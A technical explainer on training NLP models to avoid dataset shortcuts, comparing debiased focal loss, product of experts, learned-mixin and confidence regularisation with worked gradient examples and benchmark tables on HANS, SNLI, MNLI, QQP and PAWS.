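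Down-weighting can also distort predictions in other tasks. *Towards Fine-Grained Information* (2023) used DFL to detect errors in machine translation, but the model flagged too many words as errors, giving high recall but low precision. Removing the reweighting for correctly translated words raised the average F1 score from 15.3 to 23.4. The model had probably learned too little from these words to recognise correct translations.

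### Training both models together

Clark and colleagues first train the bias-only model, then freeze it and train the main model. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train both models together, end to end. For each batch, the bias-only model makes predictions and is updated using its own cross-entropy loss. The same predictions determine how much each example counts in the main model's update.

Training the bias-only model alongside the main model avoids a separate training run, but the two may share some parameters. InferSent, for example, turns each sentence into a vector, and a hypothesis-only classifier can use the same hypothesis vector as the main model. If the classifier's loss also updated the shared encoder, negation words and other artefacts would become easier to read from that vector, which would make the shortcut easier for the main model to use. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues therefore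 prevent the bias-only loss from updating any shared parameters.

The weighted loss must not train the bias-only model. If it did, training could reduce the loss most easily by raising $b$ towards 1 on every example, which would bring all the weights close to zero even if the main model learned nothing. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use this loss only to update the main model.

With end-to-end training, the weights also change over time. An untrained bias-only model gives each of the three labels a probability of about a third, so all examples start with similar weights and the main model at first trains much as it ordinarily would. The weights spread out as the bias-only model learns the shortcut. If the bias-only model is frozen instead, the weights are fixed from the first step.

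Mendelson and Belinkov tried both versions with a very small BERT as the bias-only model, and found that neither was consistently better. On HANS lexical overlap cases where the right answer is non-entailment, the frozen version scored 75.3% and the end-to-end version 74.0%. On subsequence cases, the end-to-end version scored 57.6% and the frozen version 45.9%, but with standard deviations of about 10 and 7 points over five runs. Ordinary training scored far lower than both, with 38.9% on lexical overlap and 6.5% on subsequence cases.

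### What happens when gamma changes

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 2 by default and changed it in only a few experiments. The bias-only model used overlap features for HANS and the hypothesis alone for the hard subsets. "Ordinary test" below means in-distribution accuracy, measured on the matched development set for the HANS rows and on the mismatched one for InferSent on MNLI.

| Main model and training data | Loss | Ordinary test | Challenge set |
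|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | Cross-entropy | 84.51 | HANS 61.88 |
| | DFL, $\gamma = 2$ | 83.95 | HANS 69.26 |
| | DFL, $\gamma = 3$ | 82.76 | HANS 71.95 |
| BERT, SNLI | Cross-entropy | 90.53 | SNLI hard 80.53 |
| | DFL, $\gamma = 2$ | 89.57 | SNLI hard 83.01 |
| InferSent, SNLI | Cross-entropy | 84.24 | SNLI hard 68.91 |
| | DFL, $\gamma = 2$ | 73.54 | SNLI hard 73.05 |
| InferSent, MNLI | Cross-entropy | 69.99 | MNLI hard 56.53 |
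| | DFL, $\gamma = 2$ | 61.12 | MNLI hard 59.05 |

With $\gamma = 2$, DFL raised BERT's score on HANS by 7.4 points and lowered its score on MNLI by about half a point. Raising $\gamma$ to 3 added another 2.7 points on HANS but lowered the MNLI score by a further 1.2. The higher setting also had an unfair advantage, because the team tried five values and picked the one that did best on HANS itself. They did this because HANS has no separate development set and they wanted a fair comparison with a method that Clark and colleagues had tuned in the same way. The result for $\gamma = 2$ is therefore a better guide to how DFL performs when the test data isn't available for tuning.

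Part of the improvement on HANS is a general shift away from answering "entailment". With $\gamma = 2$, average accuracy on non-entailment cases rose from 25.4% to 48.5%, still less than half, while accuracy on entailment cases fell from 98.4% to 90.0%. The gain is much larger than the loss, so the model became better at telling entailment from non-entailment, unlike BERT trained with plain focal loss at $\gamma = 10$.

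The trade-off was much worse for InferSent. Its SNLI accuracy fell by 10.7 points while its accuracy on the hard subset rose by 4.1, leaving the two about equal. Since hard examples make up about a third of the test set, its accuracy on the easy examples must have dropped from roughly 92% to 74%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues say that the trade-off is worst when the main model is weak. InferSent lacks BERT's extensive pretraining, so it probably depends more on the easy examples to learn what words mean. Raising $\gamma$ for InferSent steadily reduced its overall accuracy but improved its accuracy on the hard subset over a wide range of values.

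The best setting also depends on how much the new data shares the training set's artefacts. In a separate experiment, the team trained BERT on SNLI and chose $\gamma$ for each of 12 other test sets using held-out data from the same source, or from the other half of MNLI where necessary. DFL improved accuracy on ten of them by between 0.7 and 1.7 points. On the two MNLI sets, whose artefacts resemble SNLI's, accuracy fell by 0.8 points on one and was unchanged on the other.

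### A 2026 variant that ignores the correct label

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained ELECTRA-small, a compact pretrained language model with 14 million parameters, on SNLI. Despite the title, the method does not multiply the two models' predictions. It weights examples as DFL does, but with a different formula:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{c_i^{\lambda} + \epsilon}, \qquad c_i = \max_y b_i(y).$$

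Here $c_i$ is the hypothesis-only model's highest probability for any label, $\lambda$ is 1.5, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The training loss divides each weight by the average weight.

This weight does not depend on the correct label, so all 1,000 "Nobody" hypotheses in the earlier example would get the same low weight, including the three that are not contradictions. Contradictions would still outnumber the exceptions by 997 to 3 in the weighted data, and "Nobody" would predict the label as well as before. The method can reduce the influence of the whole group, but it does not favour the examples on which the shortcut fails.

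The weights also vary much less than in DFL. With three labels, $c_i$ lies between 1/3 and 1, so the largest possible weight is only about five times the smallest. Mathew lists weights of 2.74 and 0.27 for examples with confidences of 0.38 and 0.91, a ratio of about ten, but the formula gives a ratio of less than four for those confidences.

Accuracy on SNLI barely changed, from 89.30% with ordinary training to 89.10%. The share of test examples on which the main model and the hypothesis-only model gave the same answer fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. Only the lower figure is compatible with 45.00% agreement, because models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% on the same examples would both be right, and therefore agree, on at least 46.8% of them.

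Mathew did not test the model on HANS or SNLI's hard subset. On 150 SNLI test examples with negation and high word overlap, the model's accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 78.9% for ordinary training, a difference of about six examples. The comparison of different values of $\lambda$ is a simulation, so it is not experimental evidence for choosing 1.5.

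## How does training in a product with the bias-only model differ from down-weighting?

Debiased focal loss multiplies an example's whole loss by one number. A product of experts (PoE) multiplies the main model's probability for each label by the bias-only model's probability for that label and computes the loss on the result, so the bias-only model affects each label differently. Geoffrey Hinton proposed products of experts in 2002 as a general way to combine probability models. Clark et al., He et al. and Karimi Mahabadi et al. applied them to dataset artefacts in 2019.

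### The product and its justification

Let $p(k)$ be the main model's probability for label $k$ and $b(k)$ the bias-only model's. The combined prediction $q$ is

$$q = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b), \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad q(k) = \frac{p(k)\,b(k)}{\sum_j p(j)\,b(j)}.$$

Training minimises $-\log q(y)$, where $y$ is the correct label. This loss updates only the main model, which makes predictions alone at test time. If the bias-only model gives the correct label a high probability, $q(y)$ is high almost regardless of what the main model predicts, so the example changes the main model little.

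Clark and colleagues derive the rule from Bayes' theorem. They split an input $x$ into the shortcut features $x^b$ and everything else, $x^{-b}$:

$$\begin{aligned}
P(y \mid x) &\propto P(y \mid x^{-b})\,P(x^b \mid y, x^{-b}) && \text{(Bayes' theorem)}\\
&= P(y \mid x^{-b})\,P(x^b \mid y) && \text{(independence given the label)}\\
&\propto P(y \mid x^{-b})\,\frac{P(y \mid x^b)}{P(y)} && \text{(Bayes' theorem again)}
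\end{aligned}$$

The last line has the same form as the equation that Xiong and colleagues used to analyse calibration. Ideally, the main model would learn $P(y \mid x^{-b})$ directly, but there is usually no way to remove the shortcut from a sentence and keep the rest, since deleting a word such as "not" changes the meaning. Clark and colleagues therefore train the product to match $P(y \mid x)$, so the main model has to supply everything except the shortcut's contribution, which comes from the bias-only model.

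The second line holds only if the shortcut is independent of the other features among examples with the same label. Real sentences probably violate this often. For instance, a contradiction that contains "not" may be a negated copy of the premise, while one without "not" is more likely to describe a different scene.

Clark and colleagues also leave out the factor $P(y)$, which makes no difference on MNLI because its labels are about equally common. If 80% of examples had the same label, both models would learn these 4:1 odds and the product would count them twice, as 16:1. In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) therefore include the label frequencies as a separate factor. They point out that a product overuses any information that both models contain, so training should remove it from one of them. If the bias-only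 model is frozen, training can remove the information only from the main model, even when it is useful there. When they used a frozen, fairly strong model as the bias-only model, the main model always performed poorly and sometimes did little better than chance.

### Residual fitting is the same method

He and colleagues started from a different idea. They train the main model to correct whatever the bias-only model gets wrong, which statisticians call fitting the residual. Their method, DRiFt (Debias by Residual Fitting), adds the two models' scores for each label and applies the softmax to the sums. Since $e^{s+u} = e^{s}e^{u}$, adding scores multiplies probabilities, and normalising the result gives $q$. DRiFt and PoE therefore minimise the same loss, which has three parts:

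$$-\log q(y) = -\log p(y) \;-\; \log b(y) \;+\; \log \sum_k p(k)\,b(k).$$

The first term is the main model's ordinary cross-entropy. The second is constant when the bias-only model is frozen. The third is larger when both models give high probability to the same labels, so it penalises the main model for agreeing with the bias-only model. Training this way was slower. He et al. trained BERT for eight epochs (passes through the data) instead of four, and their other models for 80 instead of 30.

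### What the main model learns from one example

With cross-entropy, the gradient on the main model's score for label $k$ is $p(k) - 1$ if $k$ is the correct label and $p(k)$ otherwise. PoE replaces $p(k)$ with $q(k)$. Suppose the main model predicts $p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and the bias-only model predicts $b = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05)$. The products are 0.54, 0.015 and 0.005, which normalise to $q = (0.964, 0.027, 0.009)$. The table shows the size of the gradient on the correct label's score.

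| Correct label | Cross-entropy | DFL, $\gamma = 1$ | DFL, $\gamma = 2$ | PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 (the shortcut is right) | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| Label 2 (the shortcut is wrong) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.97 |

When the shortcut is right, PoE has almost the same effect as DFL with $\gamma = 1$. When the shortcut is wrong, PoE increases the gradient, which DFL cannot do because its weights never exceed 1.

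A higher learning rate would enlarge all of DFL's gradients but not change their direction. If label 2 is correct, cross-entropy pushes down label 1 with a strength of 0.60 and label 3 with 0.10, and DFL scales both by the same factor. With PoE, the strengths are 0.96 and 0.01, so nearly all of the downward pressure falls on label 1, which the shortcut suggests.

PoE can also produce a large gradient on an example that the main model already gets right. Suppose there are two labels, and the main model gives the correct one 99% while the bias-only model gives it 1%. The cross-entropy gradient is 0.01, and DFL can only make it smaller. In the product, the two predictions cancel out, so $q(y)$ is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.50. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, describe this as the main model compensating for the bias-only model's error, and they confirmed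 that MNLI contains examples on which a small BERT is confidently wrong. The same effect occurs if the example is mislabelled, so PoE is probably more sensitive to annotation errors than DFL.

When the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, PoE reduces to ordinary training, whereas DFL still lowers the example's weight. This may partly explain why PoE reduced InferSent's accuracy on SNLI by only 3.9 points in the experiments by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, compared with 10.7 for DFL. PoE also raised accuracy on the hard subset by 4.8 points, slightly more than DFL did.

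### The product as a required margin

Rewriting the PoE loss in terms of the main model's scores $u_k$ shows how far the correct label must be ahead of the others:

$$-\log q(y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{\,u_k - u_y + \log (b(k)/b(y))}\Big).$$

The product ranks the correct label $y$ first only if the main model's score for $y$ exceeds its score for every other label $k$ by more than $\log(b(k)/b(y))$. If label 2 is correct in the example above, its score must exceed label 1's by more than $\log(0.9/0.05)$, or 2.89. If label 1 is correct, its score can be up to 2.89 below the others. For example, if the main model predicts (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), the product still gives label 1 a probability of 82%. The main model alone would get this example wrong at test time, which is one way PoE lowers in-distribution accuracy.

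Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction*, derived a loss of the same form, mainly for image classification. They add to each label's score the logarithm of how often that label occurs with the example's spurious attribute, such as a water background in a photograph of a bird. They argue that these margins are an advantage over reweighting, which does little to push the decision boundary away from rare examples. But long training may remove this advantage. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) describes earlier work showing that, in very large networks, many epochs of training can cancel the effects of both added margins and loss weights. A network that fits all its training data can keep enlarging its scores until a fixed margin of 2.89 hardly matters. Fine-tuning BERT for a few epochs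 may stop well before that point.

### When weighting and products agree

Some weighting schemes have the same goal as PoE. One of them, inverse weighting, multiplies each example's loss by $1/b(y)$. Xiong and colleagues show that a main model flexible enough to minimise either loss exactly would learn

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto \frac{P(y \mid x)}{b(y)}.$$

The two methods also gave similar results in their experiments. Without calibration, inverse weighting and PoE were within 1.2 points of each other on five of six challenge-set comparisons. In the sixth, the bias-only model was a BERT trained on a small part of MNLI instead of a model of a named shortcut. PoE scored 69.0% on HANS and inverse weighting 64.7%. Inverse weighting was also much less stable on MNLI, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points compared with 0.2 for PoE. Very large weights may have caused this instability, since a probability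 of 0.01 gives a weight of 100.

DFL matches this solution with two labels and $\gamma = 1$, but with three labels it can leave most of a shortcut in place.

### Three synthetic shortcuts

Clark and colleagues compared the methods on three versions of MNLI with artificial shortcuts. They added "0", "1" or "2" to the start of each hypothesis, with one digit for each label, and gave the bias-only model only this digit. The main model was a recurrent network similar to ESIM.

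- Indicator: the digit stands for the correct label 80% of the time.
- Excluder: the digit stands for the correct label only 3% of the time, so it mostly rules that label out.
- Dependent: a second digit, at the end of the hypothesis, shows whether the first is reliable. In 80% of examples, the last digit is "0" and the first stands for the correct label with 90% probability. In the remaining 20%, the last digit is "1" and the first is random.

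Each cell of the table gives one accuracy on test data where the first digit is random and another on test data where the shortcut still works. The weighting baseline weights each example's loss by $1-b(y)$, which is DFL with $\gamma = 1$. In learned-mixin, the main model learns how much weight to give the bias-only model for each example.

| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
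| Ordinary | 69.4 / 86.5 | 68.1 / 83.6 | 63.2 / 87.9 |
| Weighting | 75.4 / 82.7 | 70.4 / 83.3 | 69.8 / 85.5 |
| PoE | 76.3 / 81.3 | 77.3 / 80.4 | 71.9 / 85.0 |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 / 81.4 | 77.8 / 78.9 | 75.8 / 77.7 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 76.8 / 77.7 | 77.9 / 78.6 | 75.8 / 76.7 |
| Ordinary, on data with random digits | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

All the debiasing methods worked on Indicator, but weighting recovered little of the lost accuracy on Excluder. Of every 100 hypotheses that start with "0", about 3 are entailments, and the other two labels have 48.5 each. The bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of about 0.49 on nearly every example, so most examples get a weight of about 0.5, while the rare entailments get 0.97. In the weighted data, entailments still make up only 5.5% of these hypotheses, so "0" remains strong evidence against entailment. Setting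 $\gamma$ to 2 would raise their share to only 10%. PoE instead divides each label's probability by the bias-only model's estimate, which makes the three labels equally likely.

Clark and colleagues see this as a general weakness of reweighting, which needs at least a few examples without the shortcut. The choice of weights also matters. Inverse weights would be about 33 for the entailments and 2 for the other examples. They would balance the labels, but a small number of examples would then dominate training.

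Dependent breaks the independence assumption because the last digit indicates how reliable the first is. The bias-only model cannot see the last digit, so it gives the label suggested by the first a probability of about 79% on every example, even when the first digit is random. In those cases, the product would favour the suggested label too much, so the main model learns to compensate by lowering its own probability for that label. The two errors cancel out in training, but only the main model's error remains at test time. When the last digit was "1", meaning that the first was random, the PoE model gave the suggested label 22.5% on average, whereas an unbiased model would give it 33%.

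### Learned-mixin and its gate

Learned-mixin avoids this over-correction by adding a gate $g(x)$, a number that the main model computes for each example:

$$q = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x)\log b\big), \qquad g(x) = \log\big(1 + e^{\,w \cdot h}\big).$$

Here $h$ is the main model's last hidden layer and $w$ is a learned vector. The formula keeps the gate $g$ positive, so it can never reverse the bias-only model's evidence. The method is PoE when $g = 1$ and ordinary training when $g = 0$.

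On Dependent, the gate was 0.00 when the first digit was random and averaged 1.91 otherwise. It probably exceeded 1 because the bias-only model's estimate of 79% is too low for those examples, where the digit is right 90% of the time. The main model no longer had to compensate, and it gave the suggested label an average probability of 34.5%.

The gate can also undo the debiasing, because the training loss depends only on the combined prediction. The main model receives the whole input, including the shortcut, so it can learn the shortcut itself and set the gate to zero everywhere. The combined loss is then just as low, but the method is equivalent to ordinary training.

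To prevent this, Clark and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the entropy of $\mathrm{softmax}(g(x)\log b)$, the bias-only model's contribution after gating. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads over the labels. For $b = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05)$, it is 1.10 at $g = 0$, where all labels are equally likely, 0.39 at $g = 1$ and 0.04 at $g = 2$. The penalty therefore pushes $g$ up, and the cross-entropy loss keeps it from growing without limit.

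The gate did collapse on Adversarial SQuAD, the question answering test with distractor sentences. With the more closely tailored of the two bias-only models, the gate averaged 0.13 without the penalty and 5.16 with it. F1 was 42.3 without the penalty, slightly below the 42.5 of ordinary training, and 51.8 with it. PoE scored 47.2. On the standard SQuAD development set, the penalty lowered F1 from 80.4 to 75.9.

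On VQA-CP, the gate was useful even without the penalty. In this dataset of questions about images, the most common answer to each type of question differs between training and test data. PoE raised accuracy only from 39.2% to 39.9%, while learned-mixin reached 48.7%, or 52.1% with the penalty. The bias-only model was given only the question type, and its top answer to questions that begin with "Is this a" was "no". The gate was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?" and 0.00 for "Is this a photo or painting?", to which "no" is not a sensible answer.

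Clark and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty on the test sets, choosing values from 0.005 to 2.0, so the results with the penalty are optimistic in the same way as those for DFL with $\gamma = 3$. On HANS, both versions scored below plain PoE when the main model was BERT.

When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues transferred SNLI models to other datasets, they used a simpler alternative, raising the bias-only probabilities to a single exponent that they tuned separately for each target dataset. PoE then improved accuracy by 0.2 to 3.8 points on ten of the 12 test sets, the same ten that DFL improved.

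### When almost every example contains the shortcut

He et al. tested DRiFt with shortcuts of different strengths, using the label words they had added to SNLI hypotheses. DRiFt lost at most about five points, compared with about 20 for ordinary training, even though its bias-only model received the whole hypothesis as input and had to learn to pick out the label word.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, even with an ideal bias-only model. Such a model predicts the correct label with certainty when the word reveals it, and gives every label equal probability otherwise. DRiFt then ignores the first group of examples and trains normally on the second. He et al. reproduced this case by deleting the first group. Accuracy was always higher than with ordinary training, but it still fell when the shortcut was very common, because few examples remained.

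If the label word is correct in every training example, the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 1. $q(y)$ is therefore also 1, and the gradient is zero on every example. DFL also has zero gradient, since all its weights become zero. Ordinary training does no better on the test set, because no training example favours using the sentences over the label word. He and colleagues conclude that such a dataset needs new or modified examples.

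Sanh and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 20,000 MNLI examples. When the planted label was correct in at least 60% of cases, PoE performed better than ordinary training, but its performance also declined as the share approached 100%. At 99%, only 200 examples would contradict the shortcut. In experiments without planted labels, they added ordinary cross-entropy to the PoE loss so that the main model would still learn from examples that the bias-only model solves. This raised MNLI accuracy from 81.4% to 83.3%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary training, but lost part of the gain on HANS.

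### Correcting the prediction instead of the training

A developer can also subtract the bias-only model's output from that of a finished model. Udomcharoenchaikit, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Natural Language Understanding with Counterfactual Inference*, base this approach on a counterfactual question: how would the prediction change if the full model replaced the bias-only model? For each label, they compute

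$$\text{corrected output} = \text{main model's output} - c \times \text{bias-only model's output}$$

and choose the label with the highest result. They set the constant $c$ on ordinary validation data, so they need no challenge examples. The method requires no retraining, which makes it usable on a model that someone else hosts.

If the outputs are log-probabilities and $c$ is 1, the subtraction divides the main model's probabilities by the bias-only model's, as in the ideal solution for PoE. A normally trained model that estimated $P(y \mid x)$ perfectly would then need no debiased training. The table gives BERT's scores before and after the subtraction, averaged over five runs. The scores are accuracy, except for PAWS, where they are macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels).

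| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER-Symmetric | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.8 → 84.8 | 65.6 → 68.1 | 57.4 → 58.0 | 31.3 → 35.1 |
| PoE | 84.2 → 83.9 | 69.9 → 72.2 | 60.9 → 61.7 | 44.0 → 50.7 |

Subtraction alone helped less than PoE training on all three challenge sets, probably because it can only adjust the evidence that a model has already learned to use. Combining the two gave the best results, which suggests that PoE had not removed the shortcut completely. Some of the improvement could come from a general shift away from the label that the shortcut tends to predict. On PAWS, always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 41, so such a shift could explain the rise from 31.3 to 35.1, but not a score of 50.7.

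## How does confidence regularisation soften the training targets?

Debiased focal loss and product of experts reduce what the main model learns from examples that can be solved with the shortcut. Confidence regularisation keeps every example at full weight and instead trains the main model to match a set of probabilities, which are nearly even across the labels where the bias-only model does well and close to certain elsewhere. Utama and colleagues proposed the method in *Mind the Trade-off* because the earlier methods lowered accuracy on ordinary test data. It builds on knowledge distillation and label smoothing.

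### Distillation and label smoothing

In ordinary training, the target is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) instead trains a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every label. The probabilities of wrong labels also contain information. For example, a model is unlikely to mistake an image of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot.

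In one experiment with images of handwritten digits, they removed every 3 from the student's training data, yet the student recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. After they raised the one parameter that controls the student's general tendency to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of them. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

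A good teacher often assigns nearly all the probability to one class, so the small probabilities of the other classes hardly affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the scores by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, and values above 1 make the probabilities more even. The student uses the same temperature during training and returns to $T = 1$ afterwards, which makes its predictions sharp again.

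Label smoothing, which *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced, needs no teacher. It mixes the ordinary target with an even distribution over the $K$ labels:

$$\text{target}(k) = (1-\alpha)\,y(k) + \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $y(k)$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. With three labels and $\alpha = 0.1$, the correct label's target is 0.93 and each of the others gets 0.03. Every example receives the same treatment, and so does every wrong label. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that this erases the information that distillation relies on. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with label smoothing made fewer errors than one trained without it (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student made more (0.91% against 0.74%).

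Distillation does not necessarily make a model less confident. Sultan (*Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing*, 2023) trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on MNLI and measured the average entropy of its predictions, which is higher when the probabilities are more even. Entropy was 0.27 after ordinary training, 0.28 after distillation from another DistilBERT, and 0.81 with label smoothing. A method meant to lower confidence on particular examples therefore has to change the teacher's probabilities before distillation.

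### The scaling rule

Confidence regularisation has four steps:

1. Train a teacher on the full dataset with ordinary cross-entropy.
2. Train a bias-only model and record $\beta$, its probability for the correct label, for each training example.
3. Raise each of the teacher's probabilities $t(k)$ to the power $1-\beta$ and divide by the sum, so that they add up to one again:

$$s(k) = \frac{t(k)^{1-\beta}}{\sum_j t(j)^{1-\beta}}.$$

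4. Train a new model with the same architecture as the teacher, using $s$ as the target. The loss is $-\sum_k s(k)\log p(k)$, where $p$ is the new model's prediction.

Here $\beta$ is the same quantity as $b_i$ in debiased focal loss. Suppose the teacher gives the three labels probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, and the first label is correct.

| $\beta$ | Target for label 1 | Target for label 2 | Target for label 3 | Equivalent temperature |
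|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.1 (confidently wrong) | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| 1/3 (guessing) | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 2 |
| 0.9 (confidently right) | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 10 |

The last column follows from the formula, because raising probabilities to the power $1-\beta$ is the same as using a temperature of $1/(1-\beta)$, which differs for each example. Unlike in ordinary distillation, the student trains at a temperature of 1, so it learns to make less confident predictions on examples with a high $\beta$ and still does so at test time.

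The targets need computing only once, and the method has no setting to tune, which is useful because challenge sets often lack development data. However, it requires training a full-sized model twice, and Mendelson and Belinkov note that end-to-end training is difficult because the teacher has to be finished first. The method may also need tuning in some cases. In question answering, *Think Twice* (2023) found it very sensitive to the choice of bias-only model, and had to choose an upper limit, 0.9, when rescaling that model's predictions.

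### What a flattened example still teaches

With soft targets, the gradient on the main model's score for label $k$ is $p(k) - s(k)$. The table shows how strongly training pushes up the correct label's score in the example above when $\beta = 0.9$. A negative number means training pushes the score down.

| Main model's current probability for the correct label | Cross-entropy | DFL, $\gamma = 2$ | Confidence regularisation |
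|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | −0.53 |

When the main model is uncertain, confidence regularisation pushes it towards the correct answer about 13 times as hard as debiased focal loss does. When the main model is already very confident, confidence regularisation pushes its confidence down strongly, whereas debiased focal loss has almost no effect and so does little to correct overconfidence learned from other examples.

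Unlike debiased focal loss with $\gamma = 2$, the rule also neutralises a strong shortcut without reversing it. In the earlier example of 1,000 SNLI hypotheses containing "Nobody", suppose that the teacher always assigns 99% probability to the correct label. If the bias-only model assigns 0.997 to contradiction, the targets for the 997 contradictions are spread almost evenly across the labels, while the three exceptions keep their sharp targets. The average target for contradiction across all 1,000 is about 34%, so a model that used only "Nobody" would learn very little from it.

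When the main model can use all the evidence, the scaling rule can make it less certain without changing its answer. In the earlier two-label example, the bias-only model gives entailment 90% and the full evidence makes it 79% likely, but an ideal product of experts switches to non-entailment. Suppose that the teacher in confidence regularisation correctly predicts 79%. The target for entailment is then 53% when entailment is the correct label and 77% when it is not. These targets average 58%, so the main model still answers "entailment".

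In general, the scaling never changes the order of the teacher's labels, so a main model that matched the targets exactly would choose the same label as the teacher on every input. This helps explain why the method can preserve accuracy on ordinary test data. Any improvement on a challenge set must therefore come from how the main model generalises to sentences unlike those it trained on. One plausible mechanism is that the shortcut mostly appears in examples with flattened targets, while sound cues also appear in examples with sharp ones. A model that uses the same parameters for all examples would then rely less on the shortcut and more on the sound cues.

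The main model also learns the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher follows the shortcut on an example that contradicts it, the bias-only model will probably be wrong too. $\beta$ is then low, and the teacher's wrong answer reaches the main model almost unchanged, as with the 77% target above. This should be uncommon when the teacher fits its training data well. Training the main model on the correct label as well would limit the effect of these mistakes. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021) does this in a related method, which smooths the teacher's output according to a measure of how strongly each example encourages shortcut use.

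### Which part of the method does the work?

Utama and colleagues tested distillation and scaling separately, using BERT-base as both teacher and main model and overlap features for the bias-only model. To test distillation alone, they left the teacher's probabilities unscaled. To test scaling alone, they trained on the ordinary labels and weighted each example by the scaled probability of its correct label.

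| Training | MNLI matched | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3 | 61.1 |
| Distillation alone | 84.6 | 64.4 |
| Reweighting alone | 84.7 | 65.3 |
| Full method | 84.3 | 69.1 |

The two parts raised HANS accuracy by 3.3 and 4.2 points, together close to the full method's gain of 8.0. The reweighting was much gentler than in debiased focal loss. In the worked example, the weight is 0.93 when $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.42 when $\beta = 0.9$, a ratio of about two to one. With debiased focal loss and $\gamma = 1$, the ratio would be nine to one. The standard deviation between runs was just over one point for both ordinary training and the full method, so the total gain is reliable, but the 0.9-point difference between the two parts could be noise.

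Later work casts doubt on the benefit of distillation alone. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, trained BERT and T5 models of several sizes with ordinary training and a range of debiasing methods, each with and without distillation. On text data, distillation changed average out-of-distribution accuracy by at most about one point. Students often relied on shortcuts more than their teachers did, especially when the students were much smaller. Cheng and colleagues did not test confidence regularisation, which uses a teacher and student of the same size, and they found that robustness transferred best between models of equal size. Still, the 3.3 points that distillation added on HANS may not carry over to other settings.

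The method also made the main model better calibrated. Expected calibration error measures calibration as the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

| Training | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Product of experts | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Learned-mixin | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Confidence regularisation | 5.4 | 5.6 |

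This is useful if someone uses the model's confidence to decide which answers to check, but it is weak evidence that the model no longer relies on the shortcut, because almost anything that lowers an overconfident model's confidence improves its calibration. Müller and colleagues reduced the calibration error of an image classifier from 0.150 to 0.024 with plain label smoothing, which uses no information about shortcuts. The results on HANS are stronger evidence. On subsequence cases where the right answer is non-entailment, the debiased model was less confident than ordinary BERT, and its more confident predictions were more often correct.

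### When the shortcut solves most of the data

Confidence regularisation needs enough examples with sharp targets, and the paraphrase dataset QQP has too few. The overlap-based bias-only model classified almost 80% of the training pairs correctly. It gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of all pairs, compared with 12% in MNLI. Since QQP has two labels, a teacher's prediction of 99% becomes a target of 71% at $\beta = 0.8$ and 61% at $\beta = 0.9$. So for more than half of the dataset, the target favours the correct label only moderately or barely at all.

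Utama and colleagues suggest that such targets give the model too little to learn from. When two targets are almost equal, a small error in matching them can reverse the prediction, so the main model can lose accuracy even though the targets preserve the teacher's ranking of the classes. The table shows accuracy by class on QQP's development set and on PAWS, where most pairs share nearly all their words but are not duplicates. All three debiasing methods used the same bias-only model.

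| Training | QQP duplicates | QQP non-duplicates | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5 | 91.9 | 69.7 | 51.7 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

Ordinary BERT and the model trained with confidence regularisation both labelled nearly every PAWS pair a duplicate. Utama and colleagues describe their result as a balance point, beyond which accuracy on non-duplicates could rise only at the expense of duplicates. But product of experts gained 40 points on non-duplicates and lost 26 on duplicates, so it distinguished the two better than ordinary BERT did. Always giving the same answer would yield an average of 50% across the two accuracies, compared with 53% for ordinary training, 55% for confidence regularisation, 60% for product of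 experts and 61% for learned-mixin.

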